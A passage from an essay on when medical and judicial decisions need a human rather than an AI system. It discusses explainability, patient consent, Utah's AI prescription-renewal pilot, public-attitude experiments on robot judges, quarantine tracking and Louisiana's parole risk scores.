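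Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. If an opaque program finds more tumours than one that doctors can follow, a hospital that insists on the second will miss more tumours. London calls a blanket preference for simpler programs a "lethal prejudice" unless patients get a benefit that outweighs the extra errors.

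He would let a hospital use a program only for the specific task on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants researchers to compare the program with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and the hospital to keep checking it afterwards. The Swedish screening trial made such a comparison for second readings of mammograms, but not for clearing scans without a radiologist.

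A program for pneumonia patients is a harder case for London. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that an accurate neural network rated people with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This pattern was in the data only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have discharged people in great danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

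London replies that the network predicted who would die *given the usual treatment*, when the hospital needed to know who needed treatment. He would restrict each program to the task on which researchers have tested it. That would have prevented this mistake only if someone had noticed that the two tasks were different. A doctor who can read the model may notice the difference before any patient is sent home, while a trial might reveal it only after patients have died.

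Explanations are therefore useful in diagnosis because they help catch mistakes, which makes diagnoses more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. If some other check caught mistakes like the one about asthma just as reliably, a patient would lose little by never hearing how the program found her tumour. The premise that accuracy is nearly everything holds up fairly well for diagnosis, at least where a diagnosis can't lead to compulsory psychiatric detention.

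### Two patients with the same cancer

Suppose that Ruth and Helen are both seventy and have the same advanced cancer, the same test results and the same general health. With chemotherapy, each can expect to live 20 months, but she will be very ill for 10 of them. With a milder treatment, each can expect 14 months, nearly all of them fairly good. (The numbers are invented.)

Let w be the worth to a patient of a month of illness, as a fraction of a good month. Chemotherapy is then worth 10 + 10w good months, and the milder treatment is worth 14. Chemotherapy is better for her if

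10 + 10w > 14, which means w > 0.4.

Ruth's son comes home from prison in a year and a half, and she would put up with almost anything to be there. Her w is 0.8, so chemotherapy is worth 18 good months to her and she should have it. Helen dreads hospitals and wants to spend her time in her garden. Her w is 0.1, so chemotherapy is worth only 11 good months to her and she should have the milder treatment. A program that ranks treatments by survival will recommend chemotherapy to both women. Its recommendation will be wrong for Helen even though it has made no mistake about her cancer, so more data about tumours would not correct it.

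The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), criticises Watson for Oncology, a program IBM sold to cancer doctors. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre trained it, and it could search more than 300 medical journals. For each patient it listed treatments in green, amber and red, ranked by how long patients survived free of disease. McDougall objects that the ranking reflects a single value, a longer life, which the patient hasn't chosen and may not know about. Medicine spent decades moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best, and she fears that people will now defer to the computer in the same way.

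McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine the ranking from the start. Helen is free to discuss the list with her doctor and pick an amber treatment, but she then has to argue against a recommendation that looks like a medical fact. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" systems, which would ask patients about their goals and rank the treatments accordingly. She thinks such a system might improve on present practice, since research suggests that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients in decisions.

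The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He thinks McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks how large data sets could make medicine more personal, and fails to separate advice from decisions. More personal medicine wouldn't help Helen much. Data about her genes might predict how well chemotherapy would work, but not whether six more months are worth ten bad ones. The distinction between advice and decisions is a stronger objection, because Watson only gave advice. But advice about what to do already includes a judgment about what matters. A program could avoid that judgment by showing Helen the two outcomes, 20 months with 10 of them spent very ill, or 14 fairly good months, and leaving out the colours.

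A more practical difficulty with McDougall's proposal is that Helen may not know her own w. Many people find out what they care about only by talking it over, and what they want may change as they get sicker. McDougall asks whether a program could keep up with these changes. A good doctor would ask Helen what she is afraid of and might discover that her real fear is pain, which the hospital can treat. A language model could ask the same question, and researchers could test whether patients choose better after talking to a doctor or to a program.

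So a human must be involved in choosing a treatment, and that human is the patient. A doctor is necessary only to the extent that patients choose better with a doctor's help. In a criminal court, by contrast, nobody asks the offender which sentence best fits his goals in life. The premise that only accuracy matters in medicine is false for the choice of treatment, but that doesn't give a doctor the role that Tasioulas gives a judge.

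### Consent and the right to refuse AI

A program can explain the risks of an operation, but only the patient, or someone entitled to speak for her, can agree to the operation. It is less clear whether she must also agree to the use of AI in her diagnosis. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons are that physicians help patients form preferences and act on them, that AI systems may be biased or opaque, and that a patient can reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care and society.

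The last ground would let a woman refuse an AI reading of her scan even if she believed it was the most accurate one available. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning (2020)*, a reply to Ploug and Holm, accepts the right but rejects basing it on the patient's rational interests, because hospitals would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This criticism is fair, since a patient who refuses surgery doesn't normally have to persuade the surgeon that her reasons are good.

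Refusing AI differs from refusing surgery because the patient is asking the hospital to find a person to read her scan, rather than asking doctors to leave her body alone. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses Britain's National Health Service, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But professionals traditionally decide how to process samples and which tests to run, so it is uncertain whether patients could stop a program from analysing their slides.

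*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* gives patients the strongest claim to refuse a language model when its use threatens their privacy, confidentiality, fair treatment or meaningful human oversight. Their claim is weaker if honouring it requires a second set of staff and systems, which takes resources from other patients. That distinction seems right, but it makes the right to refuse easy to lose. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that this right is meaningful only if the patient has a reasonable alternative. In a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent asked what would happen if AI reporting became normal and people lost the skill to read scans themselves. Patients might then still have a legal right to a human reading, but the hospital would no longer employ anyone who could do it well.

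Using this right could also harm the patient. Judging by the Swedish trial, a woman who insists on a reading without AI accepts a somewhat higher chance that a tumour goes unnoticed. But she bears most of that risk herself, which is a good reason to let her take it.

A second program could give patients some of what they want from a doctor. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion, though not necessarily a physician's. A second program would be a useful check only if it didn't share the first one's faults. In a 2025 commentary that the Royal Society of Medicine publicised, Ploug and his co-authors ask for rights to an explanation, to consent and to a second opinion. They note that patients care to different degrees about accuracy, bias and the part AI plays in their care. These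 rights let patients ask for something but wouldn't stop a willing patient from relying on a machine.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic. The state waived the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. According to the Associated Press, the patient first confirms her identity, and the system then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and changes in her health (Medical Economics, 2026), and checks for dangerous drug combinations. If it finds no problem, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

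At launch, Utah's AI system could renew prescriptions for 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. The list excluded pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, and each renewal cost $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew any controlled substance.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases for the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In Phase One, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, although some early reports described the pilot as running without doctors. In Phase Two, the system issues the prescription and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, doctors check only a random sample. Becker's gave a different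 threshold in January, under which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Phase Two is already automation, even though a doctor reviews every case, because the patient may have taken the pills before the review.

In every phase, the system must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The requirement to pass on cases protects patients only if the system recognises which ones are difficult. A patient who doesn't mention her new stomach pain may look like a simple case.

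Doctronic told the state's regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals, because the company reviewed the cases itself and they were urgent care consultations, in which patients arrive with new complaints. The AI and the doctor could also agree and both be wrong. AP reports that the only publication about the technology by July was a paper by company scientists, which had not been independently reviewed. In that paper, the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' diagnoses in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. If these were the same 500 cases, the AI often agreed with the doctor about the treatment but not the diagnosis.

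A system could easily reach high agreement with doctors on renewals. If doctors would renew 95 of every 100 prescriptions, a program that approved every request would agree with them 95% of the time but miss all five patients who should stop taking the drug. The number of those patients a system catches is therefore more important than its agreement rate.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that the AI in the pilot recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28%, the AI recommended getting more information, such as a laboratory test. Doctors thought this caution was justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in the rest. Out of 100 requests, the doctors therefore agreed with the AI on about 85, found it too cautious on roughly 9,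 and disagreed with its recommendation to renew on 6 or 7.

Those 6 or 7 cases are the ones that automation could make dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress page from about three months into the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the company had classed the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But a doctor had to approve every prescription at the time, so the lack of incidents shows only that the AI and doctor were safe together. The doctors rejected about one recommendation in eleven, so they were evidently doing more than signing. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

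Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires reassessing side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told AP that the list of eligible drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He had earlier said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths" (KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026)). According to the pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't.

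The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a doctor was reviewing every refill. That addresses the board's concern about Phase One but not about the later phases. A fair comparison between the AI and doctors also depends on what doctors do now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should need access to a patient's health record, and weighs the advantages of access against the information American clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions. The AI's longer list of questions could be an improvement if busy doctors often approve refills after a glance at a screen, but probably isn't if they usually examine the patient.

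In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Origo reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal. The state has kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), although AP reported several removals, including a drug for irregular heartbeats. Utah has also approved more ambitious pilots. Since 5 October, an app from Nolla Health has written first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

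The board and the state disagree about safety, and the board doesn't claim in its letter that an accurate renewal by a machine would wrong the patient. She has asked for the drug, a doctor chose it with her, and nobody is judging her. If the later phases showed that the system caught dangerous changes as well as doctors do, there would be little reason to require a doctor for each refill.

### One bed and two patients

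Suppose two patients need the only free bed in an intensive care unit. A program estimates that the bed would raise Omar's chance of survival from 30% to 80%, and Paul's from 5% to 40%. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible will give the bed to Omar, because his chance would rise by 50 percentage points and Paul's by 35. A hospital that puts the worst-off patient first will give it to Paul, who is almost certain to die without it.

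Someone with authority to act for the public has to choose which rule to follow and defend it, because better predictions can't settle that choice. McDougall's method of asking patients what they value can't settle it either, since both men want the bed. The choice resembles sentencing in that Paul's family may lose something vital to a decision they never accepted, and they are entitled to know the reason.

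That doesn't mean a doctor must apply the rule at the bedside. A doctor who has spent all night talking to Omar's family may find it hard to be fair to Paul, while a program would give the family's eloquence no weight. But somebody must be able to stop the program when its estimate is out of date or when it is measuring the wrong thing. If the pneumonia score had been used here, it would have put asthmatic patients at the back of the queue.

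### When an insurer refuses to pay

A program that reads scans and one that assesses requests for knee operations both take in medical records and return an answer. A radiologist wants a correct reading, as her patient does, but an insurer usually saves money by refusing an operation. An insurer could train its program to predict which refusals patients won't challenge, and the program might make those predictions very accurately.

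A refusal, unlike a scan result, is something the insurer does to the patient, and it may keep her from an operation that her years of premiums were meant to cover. She is claiming something she was promised, so she needs reasons she can check against the policy and a way to dispute them, much as a party in court does. The policy may promise any treatment that is "medically necessary", but no medical test can establish whether a year of knee pain makes surgery necessary. That depends partly on how much pain a person should have to put up with before others share the cost of relieving it.

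As with bail, one kind of mistake is harder to see than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program handles 1,000 requests, wrongly refusing 60 and wrongly approving 60. If only 6 of the wrongly refused patients appeal, the insurer learns of 6 bad refusals but pays for all 60 bad approvals. It therefore has a strong incentive to make the program stricter, and the change will look like an improvement in its records. Because each refusal costs almost nothing to produce, the insurer can also refuse far more often than it could if a doctor had to read every file.

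These reasons apply only to refusals. A patient whose insurer approves her operation in seconds has no complaint, so an insurer could automate approvals and send every proposed refusal to a person. Some legislatures have made rules of this kind for insurers. But a doctor employed by the insurer is not independent of it, and may sign refusals by the hundred. A reviewer with so little time for each case and no independence would do little for the patient, and an independent program that checked refusals against the policy might protect her better. She most needs a reviewer who gains nothing by refusing, and the case for making that reviewer human is strongest where the policy's wording leaves room for judgment about her pain.

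### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose Maria has been unconscious since a stroke, a ventilator keeps her alive, and her doctors doubt that she will recover. She left no instructions. Her husband has to say what she would have wanted, and he may confuse her wishes with his own. A program given her messages, her medical history and the choices of similar patients might predict her wishes better than he could.

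Researchers could test this by asking healthy people what treatment they would want, then comparing how accurately the program and their spouses guessed their answers. The test would be imperfect, because people may feel differently once they are ill, and Maria can never confirm the answer. Even if the program did better, Maria might still have wanted her husband to decide, because she trusted him or because he would have to live with the result. Letting the program overrule him would then disregard her wishes, although it might be right about the ventilator. Another woman might want to spare her husband the decision, and Vos has accepted that some people may prefer a machine to decide even when a life should end. Doctors should therefore ask patients, while they can still speak, who should decide for them as well as what treatment they would want.

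If Maria had no family and had told nobody her views, the program's prediction might be the best evidence of what she would choose. A doctor's guess could reflect the doctor's own values. But the prediction would be based on people like Maria, and she might not agree with most of them. If 70 of every 100 similar patients would refuse the ventilator, switching it off for all 100 would end the lives of 30 who would want to continue, while keeping it on would prolong the lives of 70 who wouldn't. Doctors can later reverse a decision to continue, but they can't reverse a decision to stop. Somebody has to decide how much that difference matters and answer for the decision, because Maria can't do either.

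## Do people want a human judge more than a human doctor?

Tasioulas presents his comparison between sentencing and diagnosis as an intuition, which would carry more weight if most people shared it. Experiments fairly consistently find that people consider a machine judge less fair than a human one. But many people also object to machines making medical decisions, and it is much less certain that they object more strongly to machines deciding court cases.

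### Parole, surgery and driving

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine experiments with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read that either a person or a machine would make a decision, then rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. About 240 people took part in each of the experiments below.

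| Decision | What participants knew about the result | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to grant parole | Nothing | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Nothing | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | It missed him and killed four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child | The child died | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
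| Whether to operate on an injured child | The child recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

The gap for parole is about twice as wide as the gap for surgery, which seems to support Tasioulas, but the two experiments differed in more than their subject. Participants learned how the operation turned out, but not what the prisoner did next. The surgery experiment compared the machine with a single doctor, while the parole experiment compared it with a committee of experts and community representatives. The driving result suggests that such details matter, because its gap is almost as wide as the one for parole even though a driver who swerves is not judging or punishing anyone.

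The operation also doesn't represent diagnosis well. It might save the boy from paralysis, but it had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Whoever decided had to weigh the chance of walking against the risk of death, which no scan can do. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) separates the two kinds of medical decision, examining how people perceive AI in diagnosis and in allocating scarce resources.

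The aversion seems to come partly from what people believe about machines' minds. Bigman and Gray's participants thought the machines were less able to think and plan than the humans and almost unable to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the gap. But when the researchers gave the medical program an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, participants thought it slightly more able to feel and no more acceptable. Chiara Longoni and her co-authors have suggested that patients also resist medical AI because they expect a program to overlook what is distinctive about them. Defendants could object to a sentencing program for the same reason.

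People can set aside their aversion to a program making the decision when they see that it performs better than the doctor. In one of Bigman and Gray's experiments, participants chose who should decide about the child's operation. Only 7% chose the program when it and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. When each participant rated only one of the two, however, the program's better record made no significant difference.

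Bigman and Gray did not offer the same choice for parole. Tasioulas cites offenders who told Dhami that they would rather have a human judge even if she made more errors, which suggests that people might choose differently about parole. But the offenders were answering a different question, and they had far more experience of judges than of programs. An experiment that gave the same people both choices, with the same success rates, would be a much better test of whether people want a human judge more than a human doctor.

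Attitudes also depend on how general the question is. A national sample of 958 people was asked about automated decisions in the media, health and justice. They worried about the risks and disagreed about whether such decisions were fair or useful to society. But when they rated specific decisions, they often thought the AI did as well as human experts or better.

Patients care about more than accuracy too. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, collected the views of 20 people in Britain, most of them from minority or marginalised groups, on medical AI. The participants were hopeful overall, but their worries included alienation, poorer care and a loss of control over their own treatment. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it can't show how common these worries are, but they resemble the worries people have about robot judges.

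### John Smith's day in robot court

The most detailed evidence on courts comes from Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In September 2020 they asked 1,710 Americans, a sample matched to the population by age, gender, race and politics, to read about a man in a legal case. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, asked for bail on a drugs charge, or awaited sentencing for manslaughter. He lost in every version, and for manslaughter he got the maximum of 15 years.

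The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the difference was 0.58 points.

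The camera case is useful because, like a scan, it depends on a physical fact, in this case whether there is a smudge. If people felt that machines should be allowed to find facts but not to judge offenders, the gap should be small for the camera and large for the sentence. It was 0.35 for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Tasioulas would expect this order, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is much the same in all three cases. The experiment was too small to settle whether the gaps differ. Given its margin of error, the true gap for the sentence could be anywhere from about 0.25 points narrower than the gap for the camera to about 0.65 points wider.

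A hearing raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points, and so did a decision people could follow. Together they raised it about as much as having a human judge did. In the second experiment, an algorithm that gave John a hearing and an understandable decision was rated about as fair as a human judge who gave him neither.

Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But hearings and clear decisions improved the ratings of human judges about as much as those of algorithms, so a human who offered both still scored higher than an algorithm that did. Offsetting therefore works best where people currently get a poor procedure, such as when a company settles a refund claim on paper. A man facing 15 years in prison normally gets a hearing already, so he would gain nothing from a machine that offered him one.

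The researchers also estimated why participants in the second experiment thought the algorithm was less fair than a human judge. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and doubts about whether it had considered all the relevant facts accounted for 27%. The belief that it did not understand John's point of view accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to make his case accounted for only 2%. These shares depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If they are roughly right, people want a human judge mainly because they expect a human to do the job better.

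That would make the preference easier to change, at least in principle. The scenarios already described both decision-makers as highly accurate, but participants apparently didn't quite believe it of the algorithm. A public record of correct predictions could persuade them to trust a bail program, but a sentencing program can't build such a record because there is no correct answer to check its sentences against.

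### Attitudes since the arrival of language models

Chen and colleagues' participants answered before ChatGPT existed. They imagined a hearing in which John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for an algorithm. Today he could discuss his motives and arguments with a language model, and people might feel differently about that kind of hearing.

So far there is little sign that the fairness gap has closed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use an automated risk score for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. It also describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which participants still generally preferred human judges to AI. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), by Demir, Rose and colleagues, again found that people rated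 decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair.

People seem less negative about legal AI in uses where it can't impose anything on anyone, such as legal advice and mediation. Participants in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) leaned slightly towards thinking that the benefits outweigh the risks in these two uses, with averages of about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they rated whether AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased, the average was 2.92, just below the midpoint.

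These studies asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2022. General attitudes may also depend on more than experience of the technology. Araujo, Brosius and colleagues surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries for *Humans vs. AI* and found that trust and political attitudes helped to explain how people saw automated decisions. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for years may still distrust a government that wants to use one in court.

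### The reassurance of a human signature

Adding a human changes people's views much more reliably than improving the machine does. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the program, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with the program's advice. Demir and colleagues found that people rated joint decisions by a human and an AI much like decisions by a human alone.

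In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a human must do for people to see a legal decision as fair. In two experiments, 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants rated decisions of the third kind as fair as those made by a human alone, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes people accept a flawed automated process.

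This finding is a reason to doubt that public opinion is a good guide to procedure. A judge who glances at a recommendation and signs it provides hardly any of the process value that Tasioulas describes, yet people are as satisfied as if she had done all the work herself. Perhaps participants assumed that even a brief look would catch a serious mistake, but the evidence on how poorly people correct machines suggests that it would often miss one.

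The human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Kim and Peng found that members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Both findings may arise because people who trust human judges less have less reason to be reassured by one, and less to lose if a machine replaces one. Neither study shows that this is the reason, but the differences between groups should make us cautious about saying that "the public" wants a human judge.

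### What a preference can prove

A hospital would not owe patients doctors of their own ethnic group, no matter how many patients wanted them. So a widespread preference for human judges can't establish a right to one unless it rests on something that courts ought to protect.

One possible reason is the chance to be heard. The legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because they let the person affected present evidence and reasoned arguments. He argued that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, sees such procedures as a form of respect because they treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. If a machine cannot understand an argument, presenting one to it is not a hearing. In that case,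 a defendant who asks for a human judge is asking for something he is owed, and the survey results show that many people recognise this.

But participants in the 2022 experiments treated a hearing before a machine as meaningful. It raised their ratings by about as much as a hearing before a person. A defender of Fuller's view could say that they were misled, because in the scenario the hearing let the algorithm assess John's credibility and emotions. That is a fair reply, but it moves the argument from what people prefer to what machines can do. Anyone who dismisses the participants' acceptance of a machine hearing also can't give much weight to their preference for a human judge.

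Huq doubts that the preference reflects anything so deep. He suggests, in a passage Coglianese quotes in The Regulatory Review, that what strikes us as dehumanising may seem ordinary to our children. The demand for human review might then be little more than an aesthetic preference about how we deal with officials. Coglianese points to eBay, where customers who have used the automated system for resolving disputes are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Vos's impression that younger people are less hostile to machine judges also fits Huq's view. But the behaviour of eBay customers is weak evidence of how people would feel if a program sent them to prison.

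Even if the preference fades, it may have been more than habit. People who grow up with courts that never give reasons may not miss the reasons, but they still have less chance of discovering a court's mistakes. A preference can disappear because people learn that the old fear was groundless, or because they forget what they used to have. Survey results from the next generation will look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, we would have to check whether the new procedure still serves the old one's purpose.

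A more modest position is that preferences matter because courts depend on public acceptance. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. Suppose a court makes 10,000 orders a year and people obey 90% of them. If replacing the judges with a program reduced this to 87%, another 300 orders would go unobeyed, which could outweigh a substantial gain in accuracy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia take roughly this view, treating the fairness gap as a reason to keep human judges, though not necessarily a decisive one. But their experiments measured ratings, and nobody knows whether a half-point drop on a seven-point scale would make people less likely to obey.

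Relying on acceptance is a problem because a court can win it too easily. If a quick human signature satisfies the public as well as a careful review does, a court that cares only about acceptance has no reason to carry out the careful review. Scantamburlo and colleagues' idea of legitimacy avoids this problem because it requires that people have rational grounds for their trust. A signature from someone who hasn't read the file gives them no such grounds, even if it makes them feel better.

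It also matters whose preference it is. A patient who insists on a human radiologist is choosing for herself, whereas the participants in these experiments were judging what should happen to John Smith. If most citizens want human judges, but a defendant who has seen how the local judges treat people like him would rather be judged by a program, the majority's preference gives him little reason to accept a human judge. Only the public's own interest in condemning the crime could justify overruling him.

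## Is the difference really one between liberty and health?

A doctor who detains a psychiatric patient makes a medical decision that takes away the patient's liberty. If decisions about liberty need a human and decisions about health don't, it is unclear whether this one needs a human. A criminal sentence differs from a diagnosis in at least six other ways, any of which might explain why Tasioulas finds a robot judge more troubling than a program that detects cancer. To find out which of them matter, we need cases that resemble a criminal sentence in some of these ways but not in others.

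### Eight features and nine decisions

A court condemns an offender and uses the power of the state against him without his consent. The judge must weigh competing goods, and no later fact will show whether she weighed them correctly. A patient usually asks for a diagnosis, nobody blames her for it, and a biopsy can often confirm it. Decisions also differ in how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the decision-maker reports a fact, applies a fixed rule or uses discretion.

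The table shows how these features apply to nine decisions in their usual form. "Rule only" means that people weigh competing goods when they write the rule or set the cut-off, but not again in each case.

| Decision | State coercion | Consent | Condemnation | Ground truth | Weighing of values | Harm of a mistake | Reversible | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Each case | High | Partly | Discretion |
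| Cancer diagnosis | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rule only | High | Partly | Fact |
| Psychiatric detention | Yes | No | No | Partly | Each case | High | Partly | Discretion |
| Quarantine | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Rule only | Medium | Partly | Rule |
| Organ allocation | No | Partly | No | Partly | Rule only | High | No | Rule |
| Refusal of life-saving cover | No | No | No | Rarely | Each case | High | No | Discretion |
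| Refusal of early release | Yes | No | Little | Partly | Each case | High | Partly | Discretion |
| Speeding fine | Yes | No | Little | Yes | Rule only | Low | Yes | Rule |
| Small claim sent to a machine | Little | Yes | No | Sometimes | Little | Low | Yes | Rule |

People can dispute which of these decisions need a human. The table is most useful for comparing two decisions that match in most columns. If one seems to need a human more than the other, the reason should lie in the columns where they differ.

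### Quarantine and psychiatric detention

In March 2020 the Israeli government ordered the Shin Bet, its domestic intelligence agency, to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. According to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021), the Health Ministry gave the agency each patient's name, ID number and contact details. The agency then searched two weeks of location data for phones that had spent more than 15 minutes within two metres of the patient, and their owners received orders to quarantine.

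More than 30,000 people received such messages over one weekend in July 2020, according to Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020). An official who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 5,000 hours, while infected people went on meeting others. Some of the orders may well have been wrong. One man who sued said he was asleep at home on the night he had supposedly spent in a room with a patient, and another plaintiff lived in London. Ynet News' *Israelis to sue state over 'wrongful' virus quarantine orders* reports that the health minister apologised for a backlog of telephone calls, and that the organiser of a planned class action complained of people "imprisoned in their homes" by tracking mistakes.

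The man in London needed a factual mistake corrected quickly. A human on the telephone or a program with access to border records could have done that without weighing his character or family circumstances. So although the state takes away people's liberty when it quarantines them, they need a quick review on request and not necessarily a human decision in advance.

In March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court limited the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with the investigation of their contacts, according to Ynet News. It left the law in force but told the government to set clear criteria for using the technology (*Tracking Citizens*, Verfassungsblog, 2021). Michigan Public (2021) reported that the court was worried about the country spying on its own citizens. This objection is to the surveillance itself and would have been just as strong if an official had signed every order.

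Psychiatric detention looks different. Suppose a hospital wants to detain Nadia, who hears voices and has threatened a neighbour. A program estimates a 12% chance that she will seriously hurt someone within a month. If the estimate is right, detaining 100 people like her would stop 12 from doing harm and confine 88 who would have done none. The hospital also has to find out whether the neighbour has been threatening her, whether her sister could stay with her, and whether she would take her medicine at home. No rule fixes how to weigh these facts against the risk. If the hospital detains her, nobody will learn whether she would have hurt someone.

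The state deprives both Nadia and the people in quarantine of their liberty on medical grounds, and nobody condemns them. She seems to have a stronger claim to a human decision. If so, the reason can't be liberty, health, coercion or condemnation. The remaining differences are that her detention is harsher, the hospital can't easily check whether it was necessary, and somebody has to make a judgment about her that no rule settles. A program could also interview her sister and might predict violence better than a psychiatrist, but better predictions would not show how many harmless people a hospital may lock up to prevent one attack.

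### Early release in Louisiana

If quarantine needs no human in each case because it follows a rule, a legislature could try to remove the need for a human in other decisions by writing more rules. Louisiana did something like this with parole. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The state cancelled his parole hearing because a risk assessment tool had rated him a moderate risk, and a new law bars prisoners with a moderate or high rating from putting their case to the parole board.

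ProPublica reports that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have such ratings, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Louisiana is the only state that uses risk scores to bar prisoners from parole automatically. The parole board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before the present governor took office and 714 in his first two years, but other changes in the law also contributed to the drop (ProPublica).

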